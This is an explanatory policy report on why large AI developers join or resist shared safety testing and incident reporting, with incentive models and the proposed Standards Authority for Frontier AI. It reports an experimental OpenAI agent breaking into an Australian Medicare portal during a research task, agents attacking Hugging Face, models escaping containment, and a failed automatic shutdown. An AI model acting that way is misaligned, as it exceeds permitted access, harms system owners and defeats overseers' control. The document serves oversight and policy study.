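# Getting the largest AI developers to join shared safety testing and incident reporting

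## What shared safety testing and incident reporting involve

Shared safety testing means that an outside party tests a company's AI model for dangerous behaviour, on terms both have agreed. The tester can be a rival company, an independent organisation or a government institute. Incident reporting means that a company formally notifies an authority, or a body it shares with other companies, when one of its AI systems has caused, or could have caused, serious harm. A scheme is a standing arrangement for either, based on law or on an agreement between the companies. Schemes mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Few companies build these models, so a scheme can miss much of the risk if one large company stays out.

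An incident in Australia in 2026 shows what happens without a working scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's account. In June, the company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was working as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as web access. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. After having difficulty getting the figures, it found a way behind the public interface of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate data on Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

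Documents that the government later tabled in parliament give the dates closely. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from them, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

- **19 June, around 4 to 5 am:** the agent enters the portal. (In UTC it was still 18 June, the date in some reports.)
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
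- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** agency staff come across the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms the flaw and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
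- **19 September:** nine days after the email, the news reaches the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The email came 83 days after the intrusion. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had the incident on record, and no reporting route would have shortened that period because OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. It noticed only because its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, and it then reviewed earlier runs. A reporting route could have shortened the remaining 29 days or more, when OpenAI knew about the intrusion but Services Australia did not. During that time, the server had a security hole that, by OpenAI's description, could be used without a private account or password.

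The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained to a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company was working through a process and "trying to come up with a standard to apply". Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. Kwon said Altman did not yet know about it, though others in the company did.

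The Australian government, which received the report, was no better prepared. It was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). (KBIA dates the intrusion to 18 July, a month later than the other accounts, which is probably an error.) In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have responded better. Australia now plans to make such reports compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

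### Three forms of shared testing, and the access each needs

In reciprocal testing, two or more developers test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A tester needs at least an account on the programming interface through which customers use the model, but that is seldom enough. Commercial models usually sit behind filters that block dangerous requests, and the developer has to relax some of these filters for the tester to learn much about the model itself. Rivals know where to look for problems because they build similar models, but for the same reason a developer will hesitate to show them anything it has not released.

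A common outside evaluator is one organisation that runs the same tests on every member's models. This scales better than having developers all test one another, which takes ten agreements and twenty sets of tests for five developers, while a common evaluator needs five of each. The results are also comparable, but only if every member gives the same access. The evaluator cannot rank two companies' models if it tests one with its filters off and the other with them on. For harder questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, the evaluator may also want to read the model's intermediate reasoning or retrain a copy.

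A government institute can do the same work and can bring knowledge that private testers may lack, such as classified information about weapons or cyberattacks. It needs access to a model before release if its findings are to affect that release, and it needs a secure way to handle the model. The developer has to trust part of a government that may also regulate it.

The Medicare incident shows that all three forms need to cover internal models and records of past activity. The model involved was internal, so a scheme limited to released products would not have covered it, however generous the access. The evidence of what it had done was in logs, and OpenAI's review spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To find such an event, a tester needs those logs, or at least the right to have them searched, because access to the finished model is a poor substitute.

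### Sharing, reporting and responding

OpenAI emailed the owner of a server about a security flaw in it, through a channel meant for security researchers. It is not obvious what to call this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

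Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and happens mostly before problems occur. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority, within a defined period, that an event meeting set criteria has happened. The information goes one way, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which falls mainly to the affected developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

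In the Australian case, the late email served as the report, and the response included closing the portal and moving its data to safer systems. Sharing here means promptly telling other developers that an agent on a routine statistics task broke into a server, so that they can check their own runs for similar behavior. The Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. A break-in by an agent could plausibly fall under the last category, which includes offensive hacking and model autonomy. Under the agreement, the developer would tell the five other companies but not Services Australia.

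The distinction matters most for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The Frontier Model Forum argues that many of these should be shared voluntarily, because broad mandatory triggers would bury the serious reports and because companies will share less if sharing exposes them to a duty to report. The recommendation suits the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports, but the worry about volume is fair. However, a threshold based on the amount of harm might well have left the Medicare portal incident unreported, since Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described its impact as "relatively minor". A threshold based on the type of event, in this case unauthorised entry into someone else's system, would have covered it.

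The Australian dates support two of the Forum's cautions. The first is that a reporting deadline should not assume the investigation is finished. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement IT-Online relayed at the end of the month lists credentials among what the model retrieved. A good reporting form would leave room for such corrections. The second is that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond, since even a prompt email would have waited for the daily sweep.

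### Seven choices in a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and sets out seven dimensions along which such systems differ. The right-hand column applies them to OpenAI's email.

| Dimension | Options | OpenAI's notice to Services Australia |
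|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Nobody had set one |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | A company, to the agency whose server its model had entered |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, though the email described a security vulnerability |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Arguable |
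| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Unsettled; a taskforce and a forensic investigation followed |

Wei and Heim define a hazard as a condition of the system. It becomes a situation once the system comes into contact with the outside world, but neither is yet an incident. In the fourth row, the hazard was a model prone to work around a refusal, and the situation arose when OpenAI let that model onto the live internet. The entry into the server was an incident by their definition because it either did harm or could have, depending on whether one counts unauthorised entry as a harm in itself.

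The choice of goal constrains most of the other choices. Learning depends on companies being candid, and a company will not be candid with an agency that may fine it for what it discloses. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both goals are rare in practice for this reason, and they suggest building separate ones. Australia did not have separate systems. After OpenAI's voluntary notice, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an inquiry that would consider, among other things, whether the company could face criminal charges. Some lawyers at other companies will conclude that silence is safer, even though much of Albanese's anger was about the delay.

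Another feature of a reporting system is its coverage, the range of people it takes reports from. More channels usually bring in more reports. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. Public databases of AI incidents have no comparable coverage, partly because they lack the industry's cooperation.

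Extra reporting channels help when knowledge of an incident is spread across several parties. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had the facts. Australian security agencies had failed to detect the breach, and no patient had suffered anything to complain of. When an incident occurs inside a developer's own training runs, reports from outsiders cannot make up for the developer not taking part, although reports from its employees might.

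### Which developers count as large

A large developer is a company with a big enough share of users, revenue or frontier models that a scheme without it would miss much of the risk. A smaller developer also builds capable models, but its absence alone would not make the scheme fail. A company can be large by one of these three measures and not by another.

The number of current users is the best guide to how many people a fault in a released product will reach, and so to how many incidents a reporting scheme would miss if the developer didn't join. Users are hard to count, because a developer may never see the people who use services that other businesses build on its model. There is also no full count of users for models that anyone can download and run.

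Revenue is easier to audit, and it indicates which developers can afford testing and which have customers to lose. But Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their money from other business, so total revenue overstates their place in frontier AI. A laboratory that has not yet sold anything has close to zero revenue, regardless of what it has built. Revenue from AI products is a better measure when a company reports it separately.

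Of the three measures, counting frontier models is the most closely tied to the risks that arise from capability. The count depends on how close to the best model a model must be to qualify, and a new release can change it within months. It also has to include models that the public cannot use. The one that entered the Medicare portal had no customers and earned nothing. OpenAI would count as large on any of the three measures, but a company with a powerful internal model and few customers would not count as large on the first two.

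The measure of a company's size should depend on the scheme's purpose. A scheme that collects reports of everyday harm should count users, while one that tests dangerous capabilities should count frontier models, including internal ones. If a scheme does both, it is safer to treat a company as large when it passes any one threshold than to require all of them. This will include a company or two that matter less, but that is a smaller mistake than leaving out one that matters a great deal. The figures need a date and regular review.

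### Four degrees of joining

Companies can take part in a scheme to very different degrees. The lowest level of participation is signing a text. After the Australian breaches, OpenAI joined technology, cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations in a call for collective action on cyber defence. Signing such a call gives outsiders no new information about OpenAI's models.

Reporting goes further because the company hands over facts, though only those it has noticed and has chosen, or been obliged, to pass on. With a working reporting channel, OpenAI might have avoided most of the 29-day delay between its internal record and its email. No reporting rule could have shortened the 54 days before that. Only the third degree, giving access, might have done so, because an evaluator with the logs might have found the intrusion before the company went looking. A company may also give access without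 reporting, by letting testers in before each release but keeping quiet about what goes wrong between releases.

The fourth degree is acting on findings, which means changing, delaying or withdrawing a model because of the results of a test or report. According to IT-Online, OpenAI responded to its own review by blocking live internet access in the research environments concerned, expanding its monitoring, and pausing training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models. It will resume training them when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place, but a company that had joined to the fourth degree would also have to satisfy someone outside the company.

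## Why joining can cost a large developer more than it gains

Signing a text costs a developer very little. Reporting incidents, letting testers in and acting on what they find cost a good deal more, and a company will normally go that far only if it gets enough back. A simple sum captures the comparison, with every term in money per year:

**Net gain from joining = learning from others + benefits only members get + expected penalty for staying out − disclosure cost − know-how lost to rivals − testing cost and delay**

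The sum compares joining with staying out, so the penalty for outsiders counts as a plus because a developer that joins avoids it. The sum includes only the developer's own interests. Harm that a scheme prevents to the public therefore counts only to the extent that it would have cost the developer money, for example through damages or lost customers. The sum describes the developer's incentives, which may differ from the reasons it gives in public.

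### What each term covers, and how size changes it

The benefit of learning from others is the harm and expense a developer avoids because another member's report or test warned it. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016), which models information sharing between organisations, identifies the information received as the main incentive to share. A large developer has more users and models, so each lesson it acts on prevents more harm. But it learns nothing from its own reports, and its testers may already have found the problems a smaller rival reports. If it contributes most of the incident reports in a pool, it has relatively little to learn from the rest.

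It is reasonable to infer from a large developer's number of users and models that it contributes most of the incidents, but no public database of AI incidents is complete enough to test this.

Members-only benefits might include testing tools, early warnings or a certificate that customers ask for. Anything a scheme publishes openly doesn't count, because companies that stay out get it too. Small developers tend to value members-only benefits more, since a large developer can often build or buy its own version.

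The expected penalty for staying out is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. In a purely voluntary scheme, the expected penalty may be zero. A fixed fine that would deter a small company may be trivial to a large one, so the penalty has to grow with the company's size to have the same effect.

Disclosure cost is what a developer loses when the information it reveals leads to lawsuits or fines, or drives away customers and investors. The closest measurements come from ordinary security breaches. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) cites studies of share prices in which companies lost market value after announcing a breach. Those announcements were public, so a confidential report should cost less if it stays confidential. Disclosure costs a large developer more because it has more incidents to report, lawyers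 prefer to sue companies that can pay, and it attracts more political attention.

People in the field disagree about how reporting affects the risk of lawsuits. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that incident reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database of AI incidents, argues that a company that took part in shared monitoring and fixed the problems it learned about has documents to prove it acted reasonably. But if a company read a warning and ignored it, the same documents would help whoever was suing it.

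Legal protection seems to matter in practice. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC, a council that gave companies a protected setting for security work with the government. Scott Algeier, who runs the IT industry's information-sharing centre, later testified that most of this work was "at a standstill", according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026). He was calling for a replacement, so he had a reason to stress the damage.

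Reports and tests can leak commercially valuable know-how to rivals, such as how a developer trains its agents or what an unreleased model can do. The leading company has the most to lose from this and the least to learn from others, much like the dominant network in economic models of compatibility, which may refuse to connect with smaller ones. The fear has some basis in computer security. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts how Next Generation Software Services reported software flaws to CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. In January 2003 the company claimed that CERT had passed the information to third parties, including potential competitors, and it eventually cut its ties with the centre.

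A developer that joins shared testing pays for staff time, computing and safe access for outsiders, and it loses sales while a release waits. Much of the setup costs about the same for any company, but lost sales grow with the size of the business. A large developer also gains less from an outside test, because the test partly repeats its own testers' work, while a small developer may get no other serious test.

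### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that one large developer has 60% of all incidents and eight small ones have 5% each. All figures here are invented for illustration, and amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Each developer's gain from learning is the share of incidents that comes from other members, multiplied by 50 for the large developer or 20 for a small one. Joining costs the large developer 60 for disclosure, 30 for lost know-how and 10 for testing and delay, and it costs each small developer 12 in total. The scheme is voluntary and offers its members nothing else, so the other two terms are zero.

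| Invented figures, $ million a year | Learning | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, with all nine in | 50 × 40% = 20 | 100 | −80 |
| Each small developer, with all nine in | 20 × 95% = 19 | 12 | +7 |
| Each small developer, with the large one out | 20 × 35% = 7 | 12 | −5 |

The large developer stays out because joining would leave it 80 worse off. Each small developer would gain 7 if every developer joined, but would lose 5 if only the small ones did, so they have no reason to join either and the scheme fails. A small developer breaks even when other members supply 60% of all incidents. The large developer supplies exactly that much by itself, while the other seven small ones supply only 35% between them.

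The large developer's loss is due more to its costs than to its share of incidents. Even if every incident in the industry happened at other companies, learning from them would be worth at most 50 to the developer, half the cost of joining.

The small developers cannot solve the problem by paying the large one to join, because their combined gain from a full scheme is $56 million a year, which is $24 million less than the large developer's loss. The nine companies as a group would therefore lose money. Society as a whole would still benefit if the scheme spared the public more than $24 million of harm a year, but none of that benefit would go to the large developer, whose consent the scheme needs.

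### Free-riding when disclosure costs nothing

The large developer in the example refuses mainly because disclosure is expensive. Companies may hold back even when it is free. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show this with a model of two firms that protect their computer systems. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and it passes some fraction of the resulting knowledge to the other. Firm 1 tries to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

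**expected cost = P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁**

Here x₁ and x₂ are what the two firms spend, θ₂ is the fraction of firm 2's knowledge that it shares, and L₁ is what firm 1 loses in a breach. The probability of that breach, P, falls as firm 1 spends more or receives more knowledge. Firm 2 faces the same problem with the subscripts swapped.

If an organiser can force the firms to share at no cost, both firms are better off. In one of the paper's numerical cases, without sharing, firm 1 would spend 10 on security and firm 2 would spend 8. When firm 1 has to share a quarter of its knowledge and firm 2 has to share half, firm 1 cuts its spending to about 7 and firm 2 to about 6.3. Both are still as safe as before, because the knowledge each receives makes up for the cut.

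Even here the firms spend too little, because each ignores the protection its spending gives the other. Together they spend about 13, but their combined costs would be lowest if they spent nearly 15. Relying on what others provide while contributing too little is called free-riding.

The arrangement fails once the firms may choose how much to share. If firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 loses its help and goes back to spending 8. Half of firm 2's knowledge still flows to firm 1, which now needs to spend only 6 to be as safe as before, nearly 1 less than when it shared. Firm 2 gets nothing in return for what it shares, so even the slightest cost of disclosure is enough to make it stop as well. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the firms end up sharing nothing, which returns their spending to 10 and 8.

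The result that firm 1 loses by sharing depends on the assumption that firm 2 responds by spending less on its own security. If firm 2 responded by spending more, firm 1 would benefit from sharing. Gordon and colleagues call that possibility unrealistic, and they are probably right for a patch or a firewall setting, but it is less clear for AI incidents. A developer that hears about a new kind of failure may well start testing for it, at extra expense, and then have more findings of its own to share.

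Other assumptions in the model make sharing look more attractive than it may be in practice. In the model, a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach. If it did gain, it would have another reason to keep quiet. Reports also bring no lawsuits or bad press. The paper's limited evidence from real companies is consistent with its pessimism. In a 2002 survey cited in the paper, about 48% of respondents said that their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said that it notified an industry sharing centre.

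Later work reaches similar conclusions. *TRIDEnT* (2019), a proposal for rewarding companies that share security alerts, describes free-riding as the equilibrium of many models in this field, meaning that no company can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Laube and Böhme (2017) survey the research in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and find that defenders often share less than would be best for society. A large caveat, which they also report, is that many theorists simply assume sharing is beneficial, often without empirical evidence.

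Free-riding affects the invented example too. When all nine developers take part, a small one gets 19 worth of learning whether or not it files any reports, because its own reports help only the others. If one small member stops filing, each of the other small ones loses 1 and the large developer loses 2.5, whereas each small member loses 12 if the large developer stops. If the large developer joined and read everyone else's reports but filed none, it would avoid its disclosure cost of 60 and lose 20 a year instead of 80. The small developers would each still lose 5, the same as if it had refused to join.

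Gordon and colleagues suggest one way to stop this. The organiser charges each firm for the losses the other firm suffers, less a fixed refund, so a firm saves money by helping its partner. This requires the organiser to know what each breach cost and how likely it was beforehand, and nobody has such figures for AI incidents.

### The model in which larger firms share more

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, larger firms gain more from sharing security information and share more of it, which seems to contradict the invented example. Two firms with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares loses some customers, who may hear about its breaches through a leak. It benefits indirectly, because its sharing makes customers more confident in its rival. The rival can then raise its price, which gives the firm room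 to raise its own.

Gal-Or and Ghose define size as the demand for a firm's product at a given price, and they work out what happens as that demand grows while the cost of leaks stays the same. A firm that sells more earns more from any improvement in its security, so it invests more in security, has more information worth sharing, and shares more. This compares a firm with a bigger version of itself in a two-firm market, which is quite different from a market leader facing eight small rivals.

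This result depends heavily on the assumption about leaks. In the invented example, the large developer has 12 times as many incidents as a small one, but learning is worth only 2.5 times as much to it. If learning were worth 12 times as much, the large developer would get 96 from a full scheme, only 4 less than its costs. But if its costs were also 12 times those of a small developer, they would come to 144, which is 48 more than it would get. Even when the value of learning and the costs both rise in proportion to incidents, a larger developer has less reason to join, because a company does not learn from its own reports. A large developer gains more than a small one only if its benefits grow considerably faster than its costs.

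The model also requires that customers trust the whole industry more when one company shares. If sharing put them off instead, neither firm would share anything. AI companies may have a common reputation of this kind. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. If he is right, the largest company has the most sales to lose. But good statistics would protect its reputation even if it didn't contribute to them, so it may want a scheme to exist while hoping that others do the reporting.

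Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms are also less willing to share information that lowers a rival's costs on every sale, because the rival can then afford to cut its prices. Some AI safety costs are of this kind. For example, a developer may run a filter on every query, and advice that makes the filter cheaper to run would help a rival undercut the developer that shared it. News that agents have started breaking into servers doesn't help a rival cut its prices in this way. On this reasoning, a scheme that collects only incident reports should meet less resistance than one that also collects remedies.

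Gal-Or and Ghose assume that whatever a firm shares is true, but concede that without further incentives it might not be. Their preliminary work on unequal firms suggests that the firm better at using shared information may have less incentive to share. A large developer with excellent testers could easily be that firm.

Two other results are more encouraging for someone designing a scheme. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because they are keener to avoid a price war. And when one firm commits before the other, both share more than they would if they decided at the same time. But both results assume that sharing softens price competition, so they may not apply to AI companies that compete mainly on what their models can do.

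### A real pool that depended on one member

Automated Indicator Sharing is a free, voluntary service through which US government bodies and companies exchange indicators, which are technical signs of cyberattacks. It is a rare case in which the size of one member's contribution is on record. The number of indicators fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. One federal participant that had been supplying about 9 million had stopped. It did so because of unspecified security concerns, The Record reports. The total rose to 10.3 million in 2024, mainly because a private cybersecurity platform had joined that March. The platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all members and 83% of those in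 the collection for federal agencies.

So a pool can depend on a single member even more heavily than in the invented example. Most of the decline in participants must have had another cause, though, because their number fell from 304 in 2020 to 150 in 2021, before the big contributor left. The inspector general blames a lack of effort to recruit and keep members, among other things. About a third of the participants remaining in 2022 had left by 2023, and the loss of material may have contributed to that.

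The service survived, whereas the invented scheme collapses. Membership of the service is a light burden, since the government covers the running costs of about $1 million a month and an indicator usually describes somebody else's attack. An AI incident report describes the sender's own failure, so membership of an AI scheme will always be somewhat more burdensome. Even so, a scheme would be less likely to collapse if membership cost small developers little. In the invented example, the eight small developers would carry on without the large one if membership cost each of them less than 7 instead of 12, although they would see only 40% of the incidents.

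## What the largest developers have joined and refused

Most large AI developers have joined at least one voluntary scheme despite these drawbacks. They are even more willing to write their own safety rules. By December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had all published policies on severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But a company can write and change such a policy on its own, and these eight have been much less consistent about joining schemes that involve anyone else.

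### Who belongs to what

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, going by the dates in the Forum's *Publications* list. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that all six members are party to its information-sharing agreement (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

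The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's institute for testing AI models. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

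The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta announced about a week later that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright provisions in particular.

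| Company | Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement (June 2026) | Testing agreement with CAISI (May 2026) | EU code of practice (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member since 2023 | Since August 2024 | Signed |
| Google | Member since 2023 | Since May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | Member since 2023 | Since May 2026 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member since 2023 | Since August 2024 | Signed |
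| Amazon | Member since May 2024 | Not named | Signed |
| Meta | Member since May 2024 | Not named | Refused |
| xAI | Not a member | Since May 2026 | Signed one chapter of three |
| Nvidia | Not a member | Not named | Not listed |

These positions may have changed since the dates in the headings, especially on the EU code, because the Commission accepts new signatures. Meta or xAI could have changed position since August 2025, and the Commission's current list of signatories would show whether either has signed.

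"Not named" is also a weaker claim than "refused", because it means only that the announcements of CAISI's agreements do not mention the company. CAISI may never have approached Amazon or Nvidia, and it may have signed an agreement with Meta after May.

The four companies that belong to all three schemes are the Forum's founders. Meta shares information with its competitors through the Forum but has refused to sign the EU code. xAI has signed something with both the US government and the EU but remains outside the Forum.

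The entries represent very different amounts of participation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum gives no figures for individual members, so outsiders cannot tell which companies contribute a lot and which only read what others share. An agreement with CAISI goes further because it involves access to models before release, but the announcements omit how many models each company has handed over and which safeguards were switched off.

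The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. Meserole cites its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, in which a version of the model solved a complex simulated network built for practising cyberattacks. The table leaves the institute out because a published result is poor evidence of an agreement. An institute can test a released model through an ordinary customer account, whether or not the developer agrees.

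### Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body with more power than any of these schemes. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a US-led body that would independently test the most advanced models. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would examine models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary.

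Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. It is much stronger than an ordinary industry association because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, which limits the largest brokers' influence over it.

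If an AI body had the same legal backing, a large developer that stayed out would lose the right to release frontier models. The expected penalty would outweigh almost any drawback of joining. The Forum has no such power over its members, and Meserole describes companies' channels to CAISI as voluntary.

The White House considered a public-private body of this kind and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news outlet The Information.

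The Wall Street Journal attributed much of the resistance to three chief executives: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. Its sources said each of them spoke separately to President Trump to oppose the body, according to NDTV Profit's account of the story. They mainly objected that it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The administration stopped developing the proposal. Officials told AI executives that it was proving difficult to agree on a framework because chief executives kept contacting the president to object.

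These reports come from unnamed people, and the accounts of the failure differ in emphasis. In the version 李 relays, which does not mention Musk, public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang stalled the order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. These accounts could all be true, since calls to the president may have reduced support inside his administration, but the lobbying has not been proven to be the cause.

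### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the federal plan stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, 李 reports. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

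More detail came on 24 September from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The three companies planned to set up the body themselves, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By 李's account, it would:

- support testing of models by third parties before release;
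- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The plan therefore covers both shared testing and incident reporting. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run its own tests or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted further tests in addition to CAISI's.

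Nobody had settled the rules for membership. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group expected the first round to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. These developers could come under the Authority's standards later if their models became capable enough.

The working group had also discussed candidates for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

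The plan follows FINRA's structure but lacks its legal backing. No law would oblige a developer to join, no agency would approve the rules, and Stan reports that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. As described in September, the Authority would be closer to a second Frontier Model Forum with a bigger role in testing. Meserole had argued against this kind of duplication in June, telling Congress that policymakers should build on existing information-sharing channels because that would be faster than creating new institutions. By September, three of the Forum's members were planning a new institution. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to respond to public worry.

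Others object to self-regulation in general. Stan notes that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

As of 4 December 2026, neither the companies nor any major news outlet was known to have confirmed that the Authority had launched, so it is best treated as a plan. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he was the best-known technology figure backing a set of principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace. The principles call on developers and the businesses that deploy AI to share responsibility for foreseeable harm. But they are not designed to shape future regulation, which makes them far weaker than the body he proposed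 in July.

### Whether existing incentives are enough

Zuckerberg argued in a post on X that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and can act on its own. Huang told a software conference that the industry needs no new laws or regulations. He thinks the industry can have both safety and speed.

Serious arguments support this view. A developer whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers can expect lawsuits and will lose customers to competitors with more reliable products. A developer also knows its own models better than any standards body could. A committee that sets a common pace might hold back a careful company because a careless one had an accident.

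Some of the companies' conduct supports this, since Meta and OpenAI have both held back models without a standards body compelling them. Meta chose to slow work on its Muse model, and Zuckerberg pointed out that it did so without first asking competitors to slow theirs. OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns at the end of September, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026).

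However, a company can respond to these incentives only when it knows something has gone wrong. OpenAI faced liability and fierce competition throughout the summer, yet its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed for up to 54 days. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed cases of models escaping the closed environments meant to contain them. In one incident on 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. These cases show that liability and competition had not made containment reliable at four of the largest developers, though they don't prove that a standards body would have done better.

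A larger weakness in Zuckerberg's argument is that a developer who finds a dangerous fault has strong reason to fix it but little reason to warn competitors, because disclosure could harm the developer. The argument may explain why Meta delayed Muse, but it gives no reason to expect Meta to tell anyone else what it found.

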